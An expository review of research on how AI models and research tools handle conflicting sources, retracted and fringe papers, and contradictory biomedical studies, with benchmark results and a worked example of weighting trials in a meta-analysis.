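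| Model | Plain | Balanced | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

For GPT-5.4-Mini, the detailed rules changed about one claim in a hundred. Qwen3-32B did worse with the rules than with no request for balance.

The scoring may be partly responsible. With the plain prompt, a model might write that experts disagree about whether cats understand human emotions, which is one qualified claim. If it has to attribute everything, it might write that one article reports that cats do and another that they don't. The scorer may then extract two firm claims, each contradicted by some document, even though the passage as a whole is balanced. Liu and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it.

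All three models are small, so a larger one might follow the rules better. The passages came from a Google search, not a body of research, and many web pages simply assert a view. The models also received only the main subject of the contested question, not the question itself, so they had to identify the disputed points. Liu and colleagues report no margins of error and call the results suggestive.

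*DebateQA* shows much larger effects. Xu and colleagues gave five models 200 questions with three prompts. The basic prompt asked only for an answer. The second told the model that the question was debatable and asked it to cover various perspectives. The third also asked for evidence for each viewpoint and a reasoned conclusion with the model's own opinion.

They measured coverage by comparing each answer with a set of short texts that each defend one viewpoint. GPT-4 wrote these texts from web documents, and people checked them. If an answer covers a viewpoint, the matching text should be easier for a small language model to predict when the model is given that answer. They measured the difficulty of prediction with perplexity, exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(*yᵢ*)), where *P*(*yᵢ*) is the probability that the small model gave to the *i*th of the text's *N* words or word fragments. A perplexity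 of 4 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. In a comparison of five models' answers, rankings based on this measure correlated with human rankings at about 0.8.

Both requests for several perspectives improved coverage for all five models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's perplexity fell from 4.63 with the basic prompt to 3.14 with the simple request and 2.35 with the detailed one. GPT-4o mini's fell from 3.91 to 2.13 and then 2.09, so the simple request produced nearly all of the improvement. With the basic prompt, between 76.5% and 91.5% of answers acknowledged a dispute, depending on the model, and the detailed request raised this to at least 96%.

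The wording of the prompts and the length of the answers probably explain some of this improvement. The second and third prompts began by stating that the question was debatable, so the model could acknowledge the dispute just by repeating the prompt. Longer answers also scored better on both measures, and the requests for detail presumably produced longer answers. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues asked different models for answers of equal length, and GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shrank.

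The two studies tested different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. *DebateQA* had models answer from memory, with room to add whatever viewpoints they knew, and scored whether those viewpoints appeared anywhere in the answer. *ConflictScore* gave models both sides, limited them to three paragraphs, and scored every claim. Asking for balance appears to help models add a missing view much more than it helps them make each sentence reflect the state of the evidence.

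Xu and colleagues also tested whether sources help. Unrestricted web search improved the coverage of GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but worsened that of the three smaller models. Restricting the search to web addresses ending in .edu, .gov, .org, .info or .pro helped all five models a little compared with unrestricted search. Claude's perplexity, for instance, fell from 3.92 to 3.54. But the texts used to define good coverage came from the same kinds of address, which favored the restricted search. Filtering by address ending is also a weak form of curation, since anyone can register a .org address.

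### Changing the documents instead

If a model's documents all argue for one side, asking for balance can do little to add the other side. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that adding arguments for one side to the prompt shifted a range of models' answers to polemical questions. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, compared two remedies using Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than those in the *ConflictScore* test.

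They added well-sourced documents that all argued for the same side to the search collection, then asked a model 210 controversial questions. The model received five documents and had to answer in three to five sentences using only those documents. GPT-5-mini, a separate model, scored each answer as +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. The average score across all the questions measures how far the answers lean.

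One remedy was an instruction to weigh the strongest evidence on both sides equally and to reflect real disagreement. The other was to change the five documents by using a small classifier to label the search results by position, then choosing two for the proposition, two against and one neutral. The table gives the average score when the added documents made up 14.4% or 18.9% of the debate material on a topic.

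| Added documents | No remedy | Instruction only | Balanced documents only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For, 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| For, 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Against, 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
| Against, 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

The instruction moved the average 0.02 to 0.13 closer to zero, while balancing the documents moved it 0.19 to 0.29 closer. Adding the instruction to the balanced documents brought the average closer to zero in all four cases. When the added documents opposed the proposition, the instruction alone had almost no effect. This is the same problem as the missing vitamin D trial, on a larger scale. NotebookLM, which was instructed to summarise major perspectives, had better material because the superconductivity papers included evidence for rival accounts.

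The average can be near zero even if the individual answers are one-sided, for example if half argue only for the proposition and half only against. The combined remedy did bring the scores close to zero in most cases with four other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6.

The fixed quota also works poorly for settled scientific questions. Choosing two documents for and two against makes sense when a question is open, and Yang and colleagues chose their questions because they were open. If the question were whether vaccines cause autism, the quota would make the system search further down the results for papers that support a link, which would create false balance. The classifier would not prevent this, because it identifies which side a document takes, not whether the document is right.

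### Telling the model what kind of conflict it faces

Whether an answer should present both sides depends on why its sources disagree. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) collects 458 questions with an average of about nine web pages each. Two annotators classified how the pages for each question related to one another, and a third reviewed their decisions. Each type of relation calls for a different style of answer.

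| Relation between the sources | Example | Appropriate answer |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | A direct answer with no alternatives |
| Complementary information | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | A combined answer, not a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | A neutral summary of the different views |
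| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | The latest information |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | The correct answer, ignoring the false source |

A standing instruction to present competing views would be right for only the third of these. It would encourage the mistake NotebookLM made with the superconductivity papers, when it described an overturned finding as one side of a current disagreement.

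Cattan and colleagues tested several prompts on six models. With a plain prompt, 59–68% of the answers had the appropriate style. When the researchers told the model which kind of conflict was present, the figure rose by an average of 24 points, to 88–91%. A model graded the answers, and its judgments matched human judgments 89% of the time on 100 examples.

In practice, nobody will have classified the sources in advance, so the researchers also had the model guess the relation before writing its answer. The table gives the percentage of answers with the appropriate style for one of the stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its "thinking" mode, and shows where guessing first helps.

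| Relation between the sources | Plain prompt | Model guesses first | Model is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |

Having the model first guess how its sources relate doubled the share of appropriate answers for conflicting opinions. The usual failure with the plain prompt was to give a single view or to strongly favour one of several. The share fell slightly on questions without a conflict, where the model sometimes expressed doubt about an answer that its sources agreed on. This is probably a much better trade-off than a blanket request for balance would offer, even though the guesses were often wrong. The best of the five models scored on their guesses identified the relation correctly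 65% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well guess better.

Another approach lets the model answer first, then shows it where its sources conflict. Liu and colleagues tried this on a two-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% with ordinary retrieval to 86.8% with a general instruction to watch for conflicts, and to 89.0% when it was given the specific conflicts in its own answer. Three other models improved less. Where the program found a conflict, Gemini corrected 74% of its wrong answers and changed 3% of its right ones to wrong ones.

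A model can detect that sources conflict without being able to tell which are right. One of the models correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages stated that chewing it was also illegal. In Cattan and colleagues' experiment, telling Gemini the type of conflict helped least when sources were outdated or false, since it still had to work out which ones were. However, only five of the 458 questions involved misinformation, partly because search engines rank such pages low, so the experiment provides little evidence of how models handle false sources.

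## Retracted and fringe papers as sources

An answer can match its source exactly, and so score perfectly on citation precision and recall, but still mislead because the source is unreliable. Several groups have tested how AI tools handle retracted papers, and one group built chatbots that answered from fringe physics papers.

### What a retraction means

A retraction is a public notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. Oppenlaender (2026) explains in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* that it is more serious than a correction, which repairs a minor flaw, and less drastic than removal, which takes the paper offline. A retracted paper normally stays on the publisher's website with a changed title, a notice giving the reason and often a watermark. Publishers retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record.

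Some retracted papers have correct results. COPE's *Retraction Guidelines*, which most large publishers have agreed to follow, list unreliable findings as grounds for retraction, whether from fraud or honest error. They also list plagiarism, duplicate publication, unethical research and manipulated peer review. In 2018 the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a trial of the Mediterranean diet because of errors in how the researchers had assigned participants to groups, and published a reanalysis with a similar result.

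Under the guidelines, publishers should link the notice to every online version of the paper, but many copies have no notice. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* cites a study of emergency medicine in which only 39% of retracted papers had a watermark. According to *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology*, more than a fifth of the retracted ophthalmology full texts on publishers' own websites were unmarked. Copies elsewhere are marked even less often. In *Downstream retraction of preprinted research in the life and medical sciences*, Avissar-Whiting (2022) found 30 retracted papers that had first appeared on preprint servers, and only 11 of the preprints mentioned the retraction.

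If the builders of a curated collection downloaded a paper before its retraction, or took the preprint, their copy stays unchanged until somebody checks it again. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched for 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022 in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers used for training language models. Gracia estimated that it contains about 12,229 of them, or one in three. For 79% of a sample of 145 papers, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. An AI model did the reading for this study, with few human checks, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool. The one-in-three figure is probably more reliable than the 79% figure because it depends mostly on matching titles and years.

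### Nine tools and 15 retracted papers

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025 for *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026). They chose the ten most cited retracted papers, including the 1998 vaccine paper and the Mediterranean diet trial, and five others retracted shortly before 23 May 2025.

The researchers asked five questions about each paper. For the first two, they gave only keywords and asked for an overview of the topic and a list of relevant articles. For the third, they gave the paper's title and asked for a summary. The last two were whether the paper had been retracted, and why. An overview that included the paper without a warning counted as an error. The researchers asked every question twice and recorded how often the two answers received different marks.

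| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Papers in topic overviews without a warning (of 15) | Marks that changed on repetition (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |

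The last three tools were built for research, yet none handled any paper fully correctly. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of them rely on fixed databases that are not regularly updated from services such as PubMed, though the answers alone could not confirm this. The general chatbots could find a retraction notice or a news story on the open web.

Fifteen papers are too few to rank the tools. ChatGPT 5 succeeded on eight, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 30% and 75%, so its lead over Claude or ChatGPT 4 means little. The gap between the two kinds of tool is less likely to be due to chance. The general chatbots succeeded in 36 of 90 attempts, and the research tools in none of 45. Thirteen of the papers were medical, and paid or newer versions of the tools may do better.

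The scoring was also strict. An answer that called a retracted paper "controversial" or "heavily criticized" counted as wrong, and a tool had to get all five questions right to be fully correct for a paper. A tool that got each question right 80% of the time, independently, would be fully correct for only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the papers. But a tool passed the first two questions if its search missed the paper, so Copilot's good result on overviews may reflect either careful selection or a weak search.

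A smaller test found the same weakness in research tools. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four tools questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging (*AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers*, 2025). Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, and none of the answers mentioned a retraction. ScholarQA comes from the institute that helped build OpenScholar, and is now part of the institute's assistant, Asta. The institute told the magazine that ScholarQA did not automatically detect or remove retracted papers.

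### What models remember about retractions

A model that cannot search relies on its training data. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. All the retractions dated from before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended, so there was a good chance that the data mentioned them. The share of papers described as not retracted was 82% for GPT OSS 120B, 84% for Gemma 3 27B and 88% for DeepSeek R1 70B. All three models were wrong about the same 125 papers. When a model did recognise a retraction, the reason it gave was usually wrong.

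The prompt may have made the models look worse. Thelwall asked them to answer "from its title and abstract", and many replied that the text gave no sign of a retraction, which is a reasonable reading of the instruction. But people rarely ask about retraction. In earlier work, Thelwall's group had ChatGPT assess 217 papers that were retracted or under serious suspicion, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or concern, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. ChatGPT gave most of the papers high ratings, such as "world-leading", The Scientist reports in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*.

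A model that rarely cites retracted papers may still be unreliable. For *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked chatbots which study had reached each paper's conclusion. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in about half of the 93. Grok 3 used retracted papers 69 times and mentioned the retraction 32 times. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, but it invented references in 82 of its answers. Since the questions effectively asked for the retracted papers, identifying them was correct, and the mistake was failing to mention that they had been retracted.

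### Chatbots built on fringe physics

Unlike retracted papers, fringe papers usually have no retraction notice, because no journal has accepted them. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) showed how a chatbot behaves when its source collection consists of such papers. They took the papers from viXra, an online archive for alternative views. Many of its authors have scientific qualifications and write in the standard style of a research paper.

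Two physicists spent about ten hours per topic choosing ten papers on each of two topics. The first was the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that describes the strength of the electromagnetic force. Physicists can measure it very precisely but cannot derive it from theory. The second was gravitational waves, ripples in spacetime that the LIGO detectors first recorded in 2015. The team did not retrain the model. They uploaded each set of papers to a custom version of ChatGPT running GPT-5.1, with no internet access, and told it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to give references that led back to viXra.

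The two physicists then marked the answers out of ten, alongside answers from ordinary GPT-5.1. The table gives both marks for four of the 11 questions.

| Question | Ordinary GPT-5.1 | Marks | Fringe chatbot | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a deeper law explain the fine-structure constant? | Not yet | 6, 10 | Yes, it follows from deeper principles | 1, 1 |
| Is there a closed formula for the constant? | No valid one | 7, 8 | Yes, several | 0, 0 |
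| What are gravitational waves? | Distortions of spacetime from accelerating masses | 7, 9 | Variations in a field or the vacuum, not distortions of geometry | 0.5, 2 |
| Has LIGO detected them? | Yes, dozens of times | 8, 7 | It has detected real signals, but not waves in spacetime | 2, 2 |

The ordinary model's marks ranged from 6 to 10, while the fringe chatbots scored zero or close to it. The two physicists always agreed on which chatbot was better, though their marks for a single answer differed by as much as four points.

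The fringe answers look well researched. The one about a deeper law gives ten explanations under separate headings, most with an author and a year, and repeatedly calls the ten papers "the literature". It concludes that the constant is not mysterious. A physicist would know that the literature contains nothing of the kind. A careful lay reader might wonder how the constant can come from the packing of spheres, knots in spacetime, chaos theory and the golden ratio all at once. But the next answer describes such formulas as mutually consistent, and a reader who doesn't know physics has little basis for objecting. The fringe chatbot is also wrong about what gravitational waves are, but this error is even harder to catch because the chatbot correctly answers "yes" when asked whether they exist and whether LIGO has detected something.

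The team members who are not physicists write that they could not have told the difference without help. That is plausible, but Collins and colleagues did not test any lay readers. They also did not separate the effect of the papers from the effect of the instructions. If GPT-5.1 had been given the same 20 papers without being told to trust them, its answers might have included a warning that the papers contradict established physics. The physicists also chose the papers, wrote the questions and marked the answers. Collins and colleagues call their work a demonstration, and a demonstration does not need a large sample.

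Developers would normally keep a model to a curated collection by instructing it to rely on the supplied documents. The same method produced a decent account of superconductivity for physicists and a confident account of why the fine-structure constant comes from the golden ratio. Whoever chooses the collection and the instructions largely determines the answer, and the user may not see either of them.

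### What peer review certifies

Accepting only peer-reviewed papers would have kept out most of viXra but let in the retracted papers, which journals had accepted. Reviewers rarely repeat the experiment or examine the raw data, and sometimes the review is a sham. Of the retraction notices for the papers Gracia found in peS2o, 22% cited a paper mill (a business that sells fake manuscripts) or manipulated review.

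Many peer-reviewed findings that were never retracted also fail to replicate. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, cites a project in which only about 36% of 100 psychology studies replicated. In cancer research, Begley and Ellis (2012) confirmed the findings of only six of 53 landmark studies. Journals prefer positive results, so published papers make hypotheses look more successful than they are. Chauhan measures this gap as the share of published hypotheses presented as successful minus the share that are true. In psychology, about 92% are presented as successful, so if 36% are true, the gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Chauhan acknowledges that this figure is rough, because it treats every failed replication as a false hypothesis and generalises from 100 studies.

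Retrieval may widen the gap, because a question that names a hypothesis resembles the abstracts of papers that support it, while a paper that found no effect may describe its methods in different terms. Chauhan cites ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use. A system that found only the early papers would give a coherent, positive account of the theory, even though a large 2016 replication across many laboratories found little support for it. As with the overturned claims about cuprates, a retraction check would not help, because nobody needed to retract the early papers.

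The absence of a retraction is weak evidence that a paper is sound, because publishers differ so much in how readily they retract. Oppenlaender counted about four retractions per 10,000 papers at Elsevier and 320 at Hindawi. This difference reflects both how many bad papers each publisher accepted and how hard it looked for them afterwards.

### Checks, weights and expert selection

The most direct remedy is to check the collection against a list of retractions. Consensus began doing this in 2025, using data from publishers, web searches and the Retraction Watch database, which holds over 64,000 retractions. When MIT Technology Review repeated its test that August, Consensus cited five of the 21 retracted papers, down from 18. The nine-tool study used the July version of Consensus, so the tool's poor result in that study may predate the change.

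Five papers still got through, and any list is likely to let some through. *Reassessment of the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources* (Salami, McCumber and Schneider, 2024) compared Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science. The four indexes were inconsistent for more than one in five of the 49,924 items that at least one of them listed as retracted. *Evaluating Approaches for Identifying Retracted Articles and Retraction Notices* (Bakker, Reardon and colleagues) measured how many known retractions different methods found in eight health databases. The best search strategy found between 75% and 97%, depending on the database. Reference managers, which researchers use to store citations, rarely found more than 64%.

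Tools that flag retracted papers in their databases also need to include the warning in their answers. *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, by the librarian Aaron Tay, describes tests in which two research assistants, scite and Primo, summarised a paper without a warning even though they had correctly flagged it as retracted. Tay also uploaded a PDF with "RETRACTED" in bold across the pages to NotebookLM, ChatGPT and Gemini, and none of their summaries mentioned it. The tests covered one or two papers and used 2025 models, but they show that AI summaries can omit a warning that any human reader would see. Tay recommends looking up the identification number of each uploaded paper and warning the user if it appears on a retraction list.

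When the label does reach the model, it seems to help a great deal. Gracia showed five models 59 pairs of passages from EU law, each with the original and the officially corrected version. Without labels, the models chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. With a date on each passage and a label on the correction, the four larger models chose the corrected passage 99–100% of the time, and the smallest, Mistral 7B, chose it 65% of the time. This is close to a best case, because the label nearly reveals the answer and a legal correction is simpler than a retracted study.

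Weighting sources by quality is meant to deal with weak papers that nobody has retracted. The system in *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) has a language model score how well an abstract reports its findings, then multiplies that score by a weight for the type of study, with a ceiling of 1. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, has a weight of 1, and expert opinion has a weight of 0.25, so an expert's confident claim with a score of 0.9 drops to 0.225. *From Evidence-Based Medicine to Knowledge Graph* (2026) describes a gentler rule, in which the grade of evidence matters mainly when two passages are about equally relevant. *META-RAG* (2025) assesses medical studies for reliability, agreement with one another, and whether they apply to the patient.

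Weighting studies only by type would give a fabricated trial the same weight as an honest one. Trials also vary in quality. In *Kurate*, Vowels and Cummins (2026) had language models grade 4,347 medical papers, most of them randomised trials, on eight aspects of design and reporting. The most common problems were low statistical power (often from too few participants), selective reporting of results, and analyses that the researchers had not specified in advance. Grades like these could support a finer weighting if the graders are reliable.

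Experts selecting papers can use knowledge that neither method draws on. They know which laboratories are careful and which early results their field has dropped, and much of this is not written down. Collins and colleagues argue that scientists learn what not to read mainly by talking to one another. However, expert selection is slow, and its effect is hard to isolate. Spending ten hours on ten papers is practical for a demonstration but not for a collection of millions. Expert selection also depends on good faith, since experts compiled the fringe collections too.

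### What strict filters exclude

Every one of these filters can remove sound work. Admitting only peer-reviewed papers excludes a good result posted last week. Weighting by study type gives little weight to a single case report, which is often the first sign of a rare side effect. Rewarding agreement between studies disadvantages a correct minority finding until others have repeated it. Excluding a whole publisher is cruder. At Hindawi's rate of 320 retractions per 10,000 papers, dropping everything it published would remove about 30 unretracted papers for each retracted one, though some of those 30 may deserve retraction too.

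Using a language model as the filter can be worse. Thelwall asked the same three models whether ordinary papers from eight journals contained "clear errors" of method. Depending on the model and the journal, they answered yes for 58% to nearly 100% of the papers, so a filter based on their answers would discard most of them. Thelwall checked a sample of the reported errors from 30 articles and found two that were plausible. Others were wrong or trivial, such as a missing decimal point.

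The same models rarely mistook a sound paper for a retracted one, raising 55 false alarms in about 49,000 answers. But false alarms can be more common when an author is known for retractions. Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a reference list with papers by Joachim Boldt, an anaesthetist with more retractions than anyone else, and by other researchers called J. Boldt. Retraction Watch reports that the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers on average. They also labelled almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's valid papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of those by his namesakes.

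Even a paper correctly identified as retracted is sometimes the right source. Someone who asks how the fear that vaccines cause autism began needs to hear about the 1998 paper and its retraction. For this reason, Labenbacher and colleagues think a general chatbot may do better to keep retracted papers and state their status, although they favour excluding or clearly flagging them in research tools. Tay would exclude them by default and offer a separate mode for historical questions. In that mode, the model would receive the retraction notice along with the paper, and ordinary code would add the word "retracted" to the citation so that the warning doesn't depend on the model's output.

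## Biomedical studies that contradict each other

Even a collection without retracted or fringe papers contains disagreements, because sound studies can contradict each other. Someone has to weigh them, as systematic reviewers do when they gather every study on a question and judge what the evidence shows as a whole. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight language models can do this. The models read the individual studies well, but on real conflicts even the best model reached the reviewers' conclusion only about a third of the time, though some of that gap comes from the test itself.

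### Four kinds of evidence

Zhang and colleagues started with a database of relations that software had extracted from biomedical papers. They looked for pairs, such as a drug and a gene, for which some papers reported a positive relation and others a negative one. For each pair, they took two papers from each side, removed duplicates and wrote a question. An AI agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash then read the abstracts and sorted the questions into four categories.

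| Category | Questions | Example | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible findings | 1,440 | How is interferon associated with leukopenia, a shortage of white blood cells? Interferon treatment is linked to it, and adding another drug, matrine, lowers the risk. | Combines the findings |
| Apparent conflict | 901 | How does oxidised LDL, a damaged cholesterol particle, affect cytochrome c, a protein involved in cell death? Its release rises in muscle cells from the human aorta, but a study of another cell type points the other way. | Gives the finding that applies to the cells in question |
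| Substantive conflict | 780 | How does ANP, a heart hormone, relate to renin, a kidney enzyme? Some rat studies found that ANP stimulates renin, and others that it inhibits it. | Chooses the better-supported conclusion and mentions the opposing findings |
| Insufficient evidence | 481 | How does sodium affect prolactin, a hormone? The abstracts cover only prolactin's effect on sodium. | Says that the studies do not answer the question |

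A conflict is substantive if differences in the studies' conditions do not explain it. Two experts in the field checked 5,000 questions and agreed about 88% of the time on each criterion. Zhang and colleagues kept the questions that both experts fully approved and used a language model to filter out further doubtful cases, which left 3,602. The tested models received two to four abstracts per question and did not search, so the retrieval errors seen in other medical tests could not affect the results.

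### Three tasks

The model names the category in the first task. In a separate request, it answers the question with a main conclusion, its sources, a justification and any limitations. A model grader gives this answer two scores. The behaviour score depends on whether the answer does what its category requires, commits to a position where it should, stays within the cited abstracts, covers the important evidence and avoids contradicting itself. The agreement score depends on whether the main conclusion matches the one the reviewers approved.

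Each model answered every question once without help and once with the correct category and rules for handling it. The table shows the percentage of answers given with this help that agreed with the reviewers.

| Model | Compatible | Apparent | Substantive | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92.29 | 93.01 | 33.85 | 99.79 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 96.39 | 92.56 | 19.10 | 99.79 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 95.14 | 93.01 | 13.46 | 100.00 |
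| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.72 | 82.13 | 12.31 | 96.05 |
| MedGemma-27B | 85.62 | 80.80 | 10.64 | 53.01 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 91.88 | 91.56 | 9.62 | 99.79 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.68 | 72.48 | 7.44 | 57.59 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 89.31 | 77.25 | 4.10 | 98.96 |

The scores for apparent conflicts overstate the models' ability because Zhang and colleagues added the study condition that resolves the conflict, such as muscle cells from the human aorta, before asking these questions. The models did not have to work out why the studies differed. When they had to classify the findings themselves, they recognised on average only 47.8% of apparent conflicts and misclassified 29.7% as compatible findings. They recognised 50.6% of substantive conflicts and misclassified 34.9% as apparent. A reader who trusted this last error would believe that both findings hold, each in its own setting, when at least one is probably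 wrong.

Another model sorted the 5,376 answers that disagreed with the reviewers on substantive conflicts. In 69.16% of them, the answering model had not committed to a main conclusion. It had misread the evidence in only 1.49%.

When models knew the category, their answers improved more in form than in judgment. On substantive conflicts, the average pass rate for behaviour tripled from 5.0% to 15.1%, but agreement with the reviewers rose only from 12.9% to 13.8%. Fewer answers stayed within the evidence (71.4%, down from 75.2%), and fewer were consistent (61.2%, down from 67.2%). When pressed to choose, models sometimes invented a reason for their choice or took the choice back in the limitations.

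### Were the reviewers right?

Low agreement with the reviewers suggests the models did poorly only if the reviewers' conclusions are better than the models'. The reviewers judged the evidence from abstracts alone, which often leave out details that would settle a dispute, such as how many participants dropped out. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other conclusions can also have some support.

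The way they chose the reference conclusions is also a concern. A formula first ranked the candidates by the total strength of the abstracts supporting each one minus that of the abstracts challenging it. An abstract's strength started at 0.65 for original research and 0.62 for reviews, with up to 0.02 added for the journal's standing. The size and design of a study made no difference, so a large randomised trial started with the same score as a small study in rats. The reviewers then checked the nominated conclusion against the abstracts. They were meant to favour stronger evidence, such as randomised trials, and to keep only questions where one conclusion was clearly better supported. But approving a plausible nomination is easier than choosing from scratch, so the formula may have influenced the result.

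One question was whether a variant of the MTHFR gene affects the risk of colorectal cancer. According to the reference conclusion, the variant raises the risk. Gemini concluded that the variant lowers it, citing a meta-analysis and a review from the abstracts it had received. The grader marked this wrong, but most rankings of evidence place a meta-analysis above a single study, so Gemini's answer was at least defensible.

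Such cases were common among the stronger models. Of the answers that disagreed with the reviewers, 41.86% of Gemini's and 28.53% of GPT-6.1 Terra's gave a different conclusion that one of the abstracts supported. If all of these counted as acceptable, Gemini's score on substantive conflicts would rise from 34% to about 62%, and GPT-6.1 Terra's from 19% to about 42%. Those adjusted scores are too high, because support from one abstract does not make a conclusion the best one, but the original scores are probably too low. The correction would matter much less for the weaker models, which mostly failed to choose a conclusion at all.

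The settings may also have held back the two best models. GPT-6.1 Terra ran with reasoning turned off and Gemini with reasoning at the minimum. More reasoning would not necessarily have solved the problem, since MiniMax kept its default reasoning and agreed with the reviewers only 13.46% of the time.

The main grader was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had also proposed the categories and was one of the models under test. Gemini regraded 400 answers without seeing the original grades, and the two graders gave the same verdict on agreement for 90.5% of them. But on substantive conflicts, Gemini passed 23.6% of the answers and DeepSeek 14.6%. The scores therefore depend on the grader, though both graders gave far lower scores in this category than in the others.

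### Counting studies and weighing them

The rules that Zhang and colleagues gave the models did not let them choose a conclusion just because more studies supported it. In a hypothetical example, six trials test whether a supplement shortens colds. Five have 40 participants each and find that colds end two days sooner, while the sixth has 4,000 participants and finds no difference. Counting the trials would favor the supplement five to one, even though the sixth has 20 times as many participants as the other five combined.

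A meta-analysis instead weights each trial by its precision. The usual measure of precision is the standard error (SE), which is roughly how far chance alone would typically move the result, and the weight is 1/SE². If the length of colds has a standard deviation of three days across people, and each trial splits its participants evenly into two groups, the weights are as follows.

| Trials | Days saved | SE | Weight of each trial | Share of total weight |
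|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five with 40 people each | 2.0 | 0.95 | 1.1 | 5% together |
| One with 4,000 people | 0.0 | 0.095 | 111 | 95% |

The weighted average is (5 × 1.1 × 2.0 + 111 × 0) / (5 × 1.1 + 111), or about 0.1 days, which is a little over two hours. The margin of error includes zero.

The five small trials could agree and still be wrong. A trial with 40 participants gets a statistically significant result here only if it finds a difference of at least about 1.9 days. Journals prefer positive results, so if the true effect is smaller than that, the small trials that get published will tend to exaggerate it.

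Weighing trials also involves judgment. The calculation above assumes that all six trials measure the same true effect. When results differ by more than chance would explain, researchers often assume that the true effect varies between trials and weight them more equally. With one common version of this method, the large trial's share falls to 24% and the estimated benefit rises to 1.5 days. Giving the small trials more weight might be sensible if they had enrolled a different kind of patient, but not if they were poorly run.

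The same issue arises with real trials. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an analysis of two large trials of a cholera vaccine. The vaccine reduced the risk of cholera by 76% in the first trial and 45% in the second. Weighting by precision alone would have given the first trial 65% of the weight. Because the results differed so much, the review allowed the true effect to vary between trials, which gave the first trial 50.8% of the weight and the second 49.2%. The second trial received slightly less weight, despite having more participants, because its estimate was less precise.

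Some research tools nevertheless show users a tally. Consensus, one of the tools that cited retracted papers without a warning, displays a coloured bar, the Consensus Meter, which shows how many papers answer "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no". In September 2025, the McGill Office for Science and Society's *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?* described a test of the tool. For the question "Can ivermectin treat cancer?", the bar leaned towards yes, while the text below it said there was not enough evidence in humans. The bar was also misleading about whether skin absorbs fentanyl quickly. The quality of each study did not seem to affect the bar, which draws on at most ten papers in the free mode.

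The wording of the question also affected the results. A search for the "benefits" of cupping, a traditional suction therapy, returned different papers and a more favourable answer than a search for the "scientific consensus" on it. This was one person's informal test, and the company may have changed the meter since. But a meter that counts papers would still mislead readers in the cold example, even if it labelled every paper correctly.

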